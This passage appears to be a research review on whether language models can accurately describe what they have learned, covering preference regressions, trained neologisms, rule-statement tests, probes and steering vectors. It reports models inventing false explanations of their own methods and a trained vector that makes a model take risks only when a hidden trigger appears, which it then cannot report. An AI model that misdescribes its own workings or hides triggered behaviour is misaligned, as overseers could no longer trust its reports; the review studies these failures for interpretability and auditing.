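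In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) applied the regression method to untrained preferences. They gave four models, each in two settings, choices between drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The researchers also asked each model which attribute had mattered most, and 61.0% of the answers matched the attribute that contributed most in the regression.

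Some of that disagreement arises because the models had to name a single top attribute. If efficacy contributes 2.1 to a choice and safety contributes 2.0, a model that names safety is barely wrong. The models' answers differed from the regression result 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, but only 11.0% of the time where the top attribute led by the widest margin.

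The regression could be wrong in the remaining cases, and Freedman and Toni call it a reconstruction, not the truth about the model. They tested it on 314 cases where the model had named one attribute and the regression had identified another, removing each in turn from the description of the options. Removing the regression's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. So when the two disagree, the regression is usually the better guide, but the model's answer still gives some information about what affects its choice.

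All of these analyses assume that the chooser adds up weighted attributes. This may be reasonable for a model trained on choices that follow that formula, but people often choose differently. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants weighed and added all the attributes. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. Morris and colleagues think that earlier studies, which assumed everyone used the full formula, probably misjudged how well people know how they make choices. They fitted several possible rules to each person's choices, after checking on simulated choosers that their method could recover the rule and the weights. The same check would suit any model whose rule nobody chose in advance.

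### Using the description as an instruction

Many learned behaviours have no numerical weights to correlate with the model's report. If a model has learned to give flattering answers, for example, its report will be a phrase or a paragraph. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for such cases, called plug-in evaluation, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They give the description back to the model as an instruction and see whether the model produces the behaviour described.

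The researchers, at Google DeepMind, added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. They froze the rest of the model and trained only the new word's embedding, using requests that ended "Give me a {new word} answer" followed by answers of a certain kind, such as single sentences. Everything the model learned is therefore in one list of numbers, and the model behaves as before when the word is absent. They then asked the model what the word meant, put its answer in the prompt in place of the word, and measured the effect:

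(score with the description − ordinary score) / (training data's score − ordinary score)

A result of 0% means the description did not change the model's behaviour, and 100% means it made the behaviour fully match the training data.

They tried seven concepts. For each, they collected single-word synonyms from the model and a longer description based on its answers to twelve questions.

| Concept | Embedding started from | First synonyms | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
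|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | accurate | statement, declaration | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive | 95% | 76% | 44% |
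| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the trained words. The model's first synonym managed only 25% on average.

We should judge the descriptions against what the new word does, not against the training data. The word for long answers closed only 36% of the gap to the target, so a description that closes 39% fully reproduces the learned behaviour, even though it falls well short of the target. The description for "like" does fail, because it closed only a third of the gap while the word closed all of it.

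Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that work on a model although no person would have thought of them. In an early trial, they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. The word also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and much larger model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

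This result shows that a description can pass the plug-in test without being true. The word "lack" passed because it had the right effect, even though the model's explanation of it was false and it does not mean "in one sentence" in English. The word would not help an auditor who wanted to read the description and know what the model had learned.

Some of the odd synonyms may describe the word an embedding started from, because training did not fully overwrite it. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and the model's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for "like" started from "single", and the model offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". "Exact" may then shorten answers simply because exact answers tend to be short. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method with Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning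 as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, starting from the vaguer word "general". Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the model's synonyms for it included "brief" and "succinct". The model sometimes explained a second word, for answers aimed at children, with words that don't exist, such as "poornessily".

The long descriptions also have weaknesses. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn Gemma's questionnaire answers into an instruction, so the descriptions may reflect how Gemma was writing as well as what it stated. The researchers suspect that this happened with "like". The description for wrong answers passed the test, at 127%, but described a different behaviour from the one in the training data. The training data contained factually wrong answers, whereas the description told the model to reply with a random word or a string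 of characters, and the test counts both as wrong.

### When a description fails to transfer

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) applied a version of the plug-in test to whole sets of preferences. Ten models described themselves, and the researchers put each description in other models' prompts to test whether those models would make the same choices on 110 questions as the model that wrote it. The score for agreement ran from 0 to 1. A model asked the same questions twice matched itself at 0.979, and unrelated models already matched each other at about 0.89, so a raw score of 0.88 has to be compared with that baseline.

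The self-descriptions produced no average gain, whether they ran to 100 words or 2,000. In every version that put a self-description in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the researchers could rule out an average gain as large as 0.01. Prompts could change the choices, since a list of the describing model's actual answers brought other models up to 0.96. The other models could also use a description. When the researchers gave a model an explicit policy, such as caution and deference to human oversight, and had it describe itself while following that policy, its description moved other models towards its choices by 0.185, compared with 0.198 for the policy text itself.

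Babu and colleagues warn against concluding that the models' ordinary self-descriptions are false. A description can be true but too vague to settle 110 particular choices, or another model may read it differently. A model that followed a written policy also had that policy in its context when it described itself. After models read the descriptions they had written, agreement with their usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918, while a passage about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954. A prompt that describes a model changes the model's choices, so a plug-in test needs an irrelevant text of the same length for comparison.

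The layout of a prompt can also produce a false result. In one condition, Babu and colleagues listed an author's answers to other questions, always with the chosen option first. The models picked up this pattern and chose the first option 62.7% of the time instead of 49.5%. This made the preferences appear to transfer worse than they did.

### What no amount of testing can settle

Every behavioural check uses a finite number of inputs, and many different functions give the same outputs on all of them, as in the "zyrpluk" example. If a model gives x + 14 on 300 randomly chosen inputs without an exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of such inputs. This bound doesn't apply to kinds of input that the experimenter didn't sample. For example, testing a model on fifty pairs of ordinary condos would not show whether it would reject any condo next to an airport.

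More tests and better-chosen ones reduce this problem, but they cannot distinguish two systems that compute the same function in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two such networks. One has loops, so its units keep influencing each other, while the other is a chain in which signals travel only forwards. After a fixed delay, both networks give every output with the same probability for every input. The researchers prove that no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the networks apart, but that recording a single internal unit can do so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

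Such differences also arise without anyone constructing them. A study by He and colleagues examined 30 small networks that had all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

This limit doesn't affect a report like "x + 14", which describes only the mapping from input to output. Checking a report about the model's method, or checking whether any report is grounded, requires evidence from inside the model, and that evidence can also be ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Even under strict causal tests, they found many incompatible explanations of how such networks computed XOR.

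## Cases where a model performs a task but misdescribes it

A model can be good at a task and still state the wrong rule for it. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, to classify short texts by ten simple rules, and it did so with over 90% accuracy. When they asked it to state the rules in its own words, it got none of them right.

### Ten rules followed and none stated

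The ArticulateRules test uses rules that fit in a sentence, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". The model sees strings of five words or digits, each labelled True or False, and has to label a new string. In a separate task, it sees labelled strings and has to state the rule used to label them.

Even with these rules, ordinary strings don't show exactly which version a model is using. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only a string containing "DOG" shows whether capitals matter. The researchers therefore devised 15 ways of altering strings to test this. For example, they misspelled "receive" as "recieve", replaced "cat" with the Spanish "gato", and split "frog" into "fro g".

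GPT-3 labelled ordinary strings with over 90% accuracy for 5 of the 29 kinds of rule without fine-tuning, and for 20 with it. The researchers kept the 10 kinds on which the model made no mistakes and trained it further on altered strings, until it scored over 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all 10.

This model scored 0% at stating the rules, even though it was given 32 labelled strings each time. A stated rule counted as correct if it described the model's behaviour, even if it differed from the intended rule. When the researchers asked the model to choose between a right and a wrong rule, it did better than chance on only about half of the ten rules.

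Training on correct explanations barely helped. The researchers trained the model to explain nine of the ten rules and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each rule. Scores stayed at 0% for seven rules and rose above 15% for only one. Nine rules offer little variety, so this result doesn't show what broader training could do.

With no fine-tuning and 64 labelled strings in the prompt, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. These averages cover only the three kinds of rule that each model classified best. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference. Because the examples were in the prompt, GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, as any reader could, without using any information about how it had classified the strings.

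### Why perfect classification does not single out a rule

Even tests on altered strings did not fully establish which rules GPT-3 was following. Sherburn and colleagues also trained it on every kind of alteration but one and tested it on the missing kind. The model scored over 90% on only three of the ten rules when they left out Markdown styling, which formats words with symbols such as asterisks, and on six when they left out inserted spaces. A model that seems to follow "contains the word 'lizard'" may therefore be following a narrower rule that gives the same answers on all the strings tested so far.

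This is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies to language models. In the puzzle, someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they equally fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Nothing in the person's record shows which of the two they meant. The function f from the earlier experiments has the same problem. Its training pairs fit "x + 14", but because the inputs ran from −99 to 98, they also fit "x + 14 up to 98, and 5 after that".

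Models can learn different rules that, like plus and quus, agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(". Some networks accepted these strings, as expected from counting, while others rejected them, as expected from checking the nesting. The rule a network learned depended partly on the random numbers used to start its training.

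A small third group of networks classified the new strings only by whether they began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the negative examples. An accurate report from such a network would have to include a rule that it applies only to inputs that were not in its training data.

### A task with a known step

A model's account of its method may look wrong but be true, because the model may work in an unexpected way. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Ryd et al., 2026) uses a task designed to make this unlikely. Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to answer without writing out any reasoning, then asked them to explain their answers.

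In the Subtracted Table Lookup task, the prompt contains one table that pairs Greek letters with numbers and another that pairs numbers with colours. Suppose the first table pairs α with 12 and β with 5, and the second pairs 7 with green. Given α and β, the model should answer "green", because 12 − 5 = 7. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. Both tables are random and change with every example, so the model can't memorize that α and β go with green. It needs to compute the difference, or something equivalent, before it can find the colour. An explanation that leaves out the subtraction therefore omits a step the model almost certainly took.

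The researchers used three other tasks. One was sorting four to eight numbers into increasing order. Another was Hot Square Capture, a game they invented in which each player has one piece on a four-by-four grid. A piece can capture the other only when moving from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. The last task was choosing the first move in a chess puzzle. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the explanations.

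| Task | What the trained models said |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Stated the rule, but unreliably |
| Subtracted Table Lookup | Gave no correct reason for their answers |
| Hot Square Capture | Invented rules, for example that the square between the two pieces must be hot |
| Chess | Llama gave false and only partly legible reasons, referring to pieces as "a1" or "c2". The explanations from gpt-oss-20b became less legible with training |

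In sorting, one explanation treated as an error is an odd but accurate description of the mapping. A model sometimes explained that it ordered the numbers by the length of their text and then alphabetically. For whole numbers from 1 to 100, this gives the same result as increasing order. For example, 9 comes before 10 because it is shorter, and 45 comes before 54 because 4 comes before 5. It is unknown whether the explanation also describes the model's method.

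The lookup result is the most informative of the four because it is less clear what the models had learned in the other tasks. Hot Square Capture, for example, has only 480 positions, so a model might memorize good moves without learning when captures are allowed. Such a model would have no rule to report, although it would still be wrong to invent one.

Ryd and colleagues also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, rewarding good moves and letting the models write out their reasoning first. They expected this to produce coherent explanations. The models learned to play, but their written reasoning was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Before training, both had said they didn't know the rules. After training, Llama gave false ones, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them. For an auditor, gpt-oss-20b's failure is much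 less harmful, because it doesn't create a false belief about the model.

### A correct answer that was only a guess

In an earlier version of the lookup task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it stated the addition rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time. The researchers nearly reported this as a success, but later found that the model had guessed the rule at about the same rate before any training.

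Addition is a likely guess for what to do with two numbers. The statement that the model adds them was true after training, but training had not made the model any more likely to say it. The researchers suspect that the model's description of sorting was also a guess, since increasing order is the most obvious way to sort a list. In the follow-up questions about sorting, the model could also see the list it had sorted, so it could infer the rule from that answer.

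Comparing the model with its untrained version exposed the problem here because the untrained version gave an answer, unlike the one asked about "kwoats". A rule that people rarely guess gives a clearer test, and training one copy on addition and another on subtraction would be clearer still. If both copies said "add", we could learn nothing about either from that statement.

### Good predictions without a general rule

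A model might also fail to state a rule because it is getting its answers some other way. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens when models learn from examples in the prompt. Each of their tasks turns one short list of digits into another. For example, one task turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Given five examples, a model had to either state the rule or transform a new list. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and transformed new lists correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

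Transforming a list might be easier to do by luck, so the researchers tested this by altering one of three examples to break the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, which means its correct answers depended on the examples. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the two tasks may still differ in difficulty.

They propose that the models rely on similar cases, and call this neighbour-based reasoning. A model that has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] can guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes something close to [10, 10, 7] without working out a formula. To test this, they varied how close the examples were to the new list. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o was right 66% of the time when the examples were random. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every number in every example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, and fell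 to 49% when every number was more than 1 away.

Close examples also helped mainly on nearby lists. After a correct answer on one list, accuracy on lists very close to it could exceed 90%, but in one setting accuracy across the full range of lists was only around 50%. A model that had found the general rule should do about equally well on all lists.

Still, 49% is high for a model with no close examples to use, and there is other evidence that models use something more abstract. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced a circuit for abstract rules in three families of models and found that it was already working before the models became accurate. With one example in the prompt, patching in activations from runs with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026)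 reports that models that state better rules for image-and-text tasks also give more correct answers, though this comparison between models does not show that any particular answer came from the stated rule. The most likely explanation is that models use both general rules and similar cases, in proportions that depend on the task.

More recent models also seem to rely on similar examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points on a plane, arranged in patterns such as spirals and checkerboards, and had it label a grid of new points. On average, its labels matched those of a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest known point, on 91.0% of the grid. The researchers then asked the model what rule it had used and drew the boundary that rule implied. In 6 of the 20 patterns, both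 the labels and the rule fitted the data. In 4, the labels largely fitted but the rule did not, and in the other 10, neither fitted.

### What a true self-report would have to say

If Claude labels points by copying their neighbours, "points inside the circle are True" misdescribes its method, however accurately the circle is drawn. A true account would be "I gave each point the label of the points closest to it". For a model in MIRAGE, it might be "I found a similar example and adjusted its answer". Neither account is a formula, so a grader comparing it with the intended formula would mark it wrong.

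A model that has learned a patchwork can describe its mapping from inputs to outputs without describing its method, but an accurate description might be long. It would have to say that the outputs follow a certain formula near the examples and become unreliable further away. The model has no short formula to report, so asking for one may lead it to make one up.

MIRAGE graded the models' stated rules against the rules that generated the examples, not against the models' own answers. A stated rule that was wrong about the task could therefore still accurately describe what the model computed.

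In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared the rules GPT-4 stated with both the true rules and the labels it gave. They showed GPT-4 written descriptions of shapes, such as "medium blue rectangle", each labelled True or False, and asked it to state the rule behind the labels and apply it to new shapes. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one only 44% of the time, but the rules it stated agreed with 96% of its own labels. GPT-4's descriptions therefore fitted its behaviour well, although comparing them only with the true rules would suggest that it can't describe what it does.

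Loo and colleagues conclude that the stated rules and the labels probably come from a common representation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 was following the rule it had just written, since the prompt told it to write down the rule before labeling the shapes. Asking for the rule also lowered its accuracy in the last quarter of the sets from 99% to 93%, so the request may have changed how it did the task. Collecting the labels and the rule in separate conversations, as Plunkett and colleagues did with choices and weights, would remove this problem.

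The lookup task avoids most of the uncertainty about what a true report would contain. Because the tables are random and new each time, the model can't take the colour from an earlier case and has to work it out. A true report of the mapping can also be short, such as "I subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the result."

### Why a model might fail to state what it has learned

Ryd and colleagues suggest that their models learned the tasks too narrowly. They trained each model on one task in one format, with only ten ways of phrasing the prompt. The models did notably worse on small variations, such as inserting a new number into a list that was already sorted. Perhaps such a narrow skill also fails to carry over to questions about the task. Some earlier results fit this idea. For example, the adapters taught a model to compute 3x + 2 but not to state the function, which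 Wang and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Variety alone isn't enough, though, since GPT-3.5 saw 3x + 2 in several kinds of code and still defined it badly. Training copies of one model on narrower and broader versions of the lookup task would test the idea directly.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to explain anything. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer any question about chess with a move. Ryd and colleagues mixed in ordinary question-and-answer data to limit this, and without it the models completely lost the ability to explain their moves. They acknowledge that for chess they can't distinguish a failure to explain a particular move from a failure to talk about chess at all. Damage is a less convincing explanation for the rules Llama invented in Hot Square Capture, because they were readable sentences. To check for damage, a researcher can ask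 the trained model to explain something related that it could explain before training.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, including butter and garlic, but never told the model about the ban. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before any training and 0.16 after training on example recipes. But it had also become worse at saying what a professional chef would use. The share of dishes for which it named at least one of the banned ingredients fell from 93% to 36%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded leaving the ingredients out lowered this share to 14%.

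The model seems to have learned to avoid writing "butter", no matter whose cooking it was describing, which would make it hard for the model to report that it avoids butter. Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the constraint, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question is so close to the original task that the model may simply have been doing the task again.

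A reader who replied to Ryd and colleagues suggested instead that a model can learn a rule either as a trait of the assistant it plays or as a habit of pattern-matching that the assistant knows nothing about. The idea resembles Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats the assistant as something like a character in a story written by the language model. People who take risks often call themselves risk-takers, so a model trained on risky choices can infer that its assistant is that sort of character. But no familiar sort of character subtracts numbers attached to Greek letters to find a colour, so the assistant would give the right colour without knowing how it got there.

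This explanation fits the contrast between the lookup task and the high scores for reports of risk-taking and insecure code. It fits less well with GPT-3.5's correct definitions of x − 1, which is not a trait of any character, though in that experiment the model arguably learned a fact about a named function rather than a habit of its own. Researchers could test this by teaching the same subtraction rule as the assistant's own answers, as the habit of a fictional character, and as a Python function with a codename. If the model could state the rule in only the last two cases, the explanation would gain support. If it failed in all three, narrow learning or a lack of ability would be more likely.

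The simplest explanation is that the models were too small, and size probably does matter. GPT-4 stated far more rules than GPT-3, and in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment accurate reports appeared only in the largest model, and only late in training. But Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than either of those in the lookup study, still gave false rules for patterns it had labelled well. Another reader objected that the lookup study covered only two small models that had not been trained to reason. Ryd agreed that more models would help but pointed out that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. The reader accepted the correction and found the results more surprising because of it. Running the lookup task on several sizes of one model would show whether greater size alone is enough to make the stated rules accurate.

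These explanations can all be true at once, and the same wrong answer can have different causes in different models. The table lists the failures described above and the signs that distinguish them.

| Type of failure | How it shows itself | Case |
|---|---|---|
| No report | The model does the task but says it does not know the rule | gpt-oss-20b on Hot Square Capture |
| Invented rule | The model states a fluent rule that conflicts with its own outputs or omits a step it must have taken | Both models on Subtracted Table Lookup |
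| Lucky guess | The model states the right rule, but did so equally often before training | The addition version of the lookup task |
| Rule too broad | The stated rule fits ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones | A bracket network described as "checking the nesting" when it counts |
| Formula for a patchwork | The model states a general rule, but its accuracy depends on having similar examples | Claude Opus 4.6 on some patterns of points |
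| Suppressed words | The model cannot name the thing it avoids, even when describing someone else | Llama 3.1 8B on banned ingredients |
| Damaged explanations | The model can no longer answer other questions on the same subject | Both models after long training on chess |
| Wrong yardstick | The stated rule differs from the intended one but predicts the model's own answers | GPT-4 labelling shapes described in words |

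## What probes and steering vectors show about a stated function

Even if a probe can decode the constant 14 from the activations at f's codename, the model may not use it. The constant may also be present when a probe fails to decode it. Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from either result, even on tasks much simpler than learning a function.

### What a probe can miss or mistake

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested what probes can find in a model's activations at the end of a prompt, just before the model answers. Merin made ten copies of each arithmetic word problem, identical except for one digit of one number, so any difference among their activations had to come from that digit. A probe that compared the copies identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. An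 ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified the digit 12% to 27% of the time, and training on 45,000 questions raised its best score to 52%. The digit was present in the activations, but it changed them so little that the ordinary probe mostly missed it.

Merin did not show that the models used the digit at that position. Still, a model could use a value that an ordinary probe can barely detect, so a probe's failure to detect the constant 14 would be weak evidence against "x + 14".

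The opposite error appeared when Qwen2.5-7B completed the sentence "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". If X is Marseille, the model has to work out that the country is France, which the prompt never mentions. At the prompt's last token, a simple readout identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onward. Merin then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt about a city in another country. Up to layer 20, this didn't change the answer. The same replacement at the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The model was using the country information at the city's name, and the copy that the readout found at the last token had no effect.

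A probe for a computed value can also succeed by reading the inputs. Every word that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. This is a serious problem for f because, in runs of f alone, each output goes with exactly one input. A probe trained on those runs can give the output 33 by recognising the input 19, whether or not the model has computed 33.

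Training the probe on more functions helps, but not enough. Suppose every function has the form x + k. A linear regression can read x from one part of the activations and k from another and add them itself, so it would output the right sum even if the model had never done the addition.

Merin probes for a value that can't be fully recovered from separate copies of the inputs, such as the remainder when the sum is divided by 5. Only the amount by which the probe's score exceeds the best score available from the inputs alone counts as evidence. A second check is to change the operation. If the activations reflect a real sum, a + b should stand out in addition problems and a − b in subtraction problems.

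Merin tests whether the model uses the value by replacing only the part of the activations that carries it, after removing whatever carries the copied inputs. In one set of arithmetic problems, replacing the part that seemed to carry an intermediate result changed the number the model wrote in 30% of pairs. With the copied digit removed, this fell to 2%, so most of the apparent effect had come from the input.

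### Controls for an intervention

Changing the activations along a direction may also affect the output for reasons unrelated to what the direction is supposed to represent. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer. The sentence made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers and looked for a direction in the activations that represented which answer the expert had chosen.

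In one model, the direction recovered the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Altering the activations along it also changed the model's next-word probabilities during the explanation more than altering them along a random direction of similar geometry did. But Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it could not represent the expert's choice, and this direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. The effect is therefore weaker evidence that the explanation draws on the expert's choice than the comparison with a random direction suggests.

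The same control would work for f. A researcher who fits a direction for the constant across many codenames should fit a second direction with the constants shuffled among the codenames, and count only the difference between the two directions' effects. If there is no difference, that test has failed, but the model could still be using the constant in another layer or form. Eftekharizadeh recommends calling such a result "not established".

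### One vector at the codename

Researchers can use steering vectors to try to put a learned function into a model's activations, rather than search for it there, and then see what else changes. Wang and colleagues did this with codenamed functions in Gemma 3 12B after noticing something odd about the adapters they had trained.

In one experiment, researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added to that layer's output at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage of naval history. The adapter had a width of 64, so it could have added very different vectors to different texts. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Ignoring the sign, nearly all 780 pairs of vectors had a similarity close to 1, so the adapter was adding vectors along almost the same line in both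 texts.

If the adapter only adds one direction, that direction should work without the adapter. The researchers extracted it by averaging the recorded vectors, then added it to the original model. Adding it in early layers made the model describe 3x + 2, though less reliably than the adapter did.

Next they trained a vector from scratch instead of an adapter. For functions and cities, they added the vector only at the codename and adjusted it until the model gave the right outputs, leaving Gemma's weights unchanged. None of the training examples contained a definition, but the model with the vector could state the function when asked. Trained vectors did at least as well as adapters across functions, cities and risk preferences.

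| What the model learned | Best layer for a one-layer adapter | Where the researchers added a trained vector | Vocabulary closest to the direction taken from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function 3x + 2 | 2 | At the codename | No clear meaning |
| That a codenamed city is Tokyo | 15 | At the codename | No clear meaning ("teger", "URI", "engender") |
| To choose safe or risky options | 22 | At the last token before the answer | For safety, "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet" |

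Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma already represents ideas such as "risky" or "Tokyo", and that many of its circuits use these representations. Training finds a vector that activates the relevant representation. The circuits that choose between lotteries, predict distances or write definitions then all respond to it, although training used only one of them.

Hewitt and colleagues' invented words are also single trained vectors and work in much the same way. The words often worked in new combinations, such as a request for an answer that was both flattering and a single sentence long, and even when negated, as one would expect if the rest of the network treats each vector as a word with a meaning. However, the trained embeddings were sometimes unusually large, which made the researchers worry about how they would behave more generally.

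### Different vectors with the same effect

Wang and colleagues tested whether their trained vectors turn the codename into the real name. They averaged the activations for a real name such as "divide_by_four" over many uses and subtracted the activations for the codename. Adding the resulting vector at the codename in an early layer also worked well, but the trained vectors barely resembled it. A trained vector was no closer to the subtraction vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another.

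Two dissimilar vectors may produce the same function because they share a small component that produces nearly all of the effect, or because the network has several routes to that function. Either way, a researcher can't identify an unknown function by comparing its vector with a catalogue of known ones. Low similarity between two vectors is also poor evidence that they represent different functions. The reliable way to find out what a vector does is to add it to the model and test the outputs.

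### When the vector supports the report, and when it doesn't

The codename experiment is the best evidence so far that a report such as "3x + 2" can be grounded in the computation. Morris and Plunkett worried that training might change the computation and separately strengthen a link between the codename and a phrase. This is hard to rule out after a full fine-tune. The codename experiment trained only one vector and froze the network, so such a link could not be stored anywhere else. Nothing in the training favored such a link either, because the vector changed only in ways that improved the outputs. The simplest explanation for the correct definition is that the frozen network uses the same information in the vector to compute the function and to describe it.

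The vector contains thousands of numbers, so one part of it might make the model produce the function's outputs while another makes it state the definition. Showing that both depend on the same part would require dividing the vector and testing the parts separately.

A model can learn a function without being able to state it, though. The model with adapters on all layers, which could almost never state 3x + 2, was no better at naming the hidden city. If overfitting was the cause, these adapters had learned the training task at least as thoroughly. So a finding that one vector supports both the behaviour and the report can't be extended from the model with that vector to a model that learned the same function through a different kind of training.

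The hidden-trigger task separates the two abilities even within a single vector. Wang and colleagues added a vector to the last token of every prompt, and that was enough to make Gemma take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. They have a plausible explanation for how a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In a transformer, each position uses a list of numbers called a query to find relevant information in the earlier text. The vector may change the query at the last position so that it picks up the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

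If the account is right, it may explain why the model could not report its trigger. A vector for risk adds something like the idea of risk to every answer, including answers about the model itself. But a vector that modifies a search adds no such content when the trigger is absent, as it is from a question about the model's habits. This explanation is speculative, because adapters failed at the same task, so the failure may have another cause.

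### Self-knowledge, or a concept in every answer

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this work to models that describe their own habits. Their smallest adapter matched much larger ones on risk and insecure code. It has a width of 1, so it can only add more or less of one fixed direction. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a constant steering vector, which they obtained in two ways.

| Training | Correct self-descriptions with the smallest adapter | With a vector extracted from the adapter | With a vector trained directly |
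|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The researchers also looked for a shared direction for self-awareness. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, separately on risky choices and on insecure code. Risk and insecure-code vectors derived by the same method had a similarity between −0.01 and 0.02. The researchers then removed from each risk vector the part it shared with an insecure-code vector, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking 92% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the model has no unified sense of itself and may be adopting separate "self-aware personas".

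The low similarity adds little to this conclusion, because Wang and colleagues found low similarity between vectors for the same function. The removal test is better evidence, and so is the failure of each vector to produce the other's self-descriptions. But these tests only show that the two vectors are different, not that either one contains anything about the model.

A simpler explanation is that the risk vector makes the idea of risk more prominent in whatever the model writes. That would explain why the model picks the risky option when choosing between two lotteries and also answers "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", even if it doesn't represent anything about its own choices. The words closest to Wang and colleagues' safety vector fit this explanation, since a vector that promotes "cautious" would make "safety" a likely answer to many questions.

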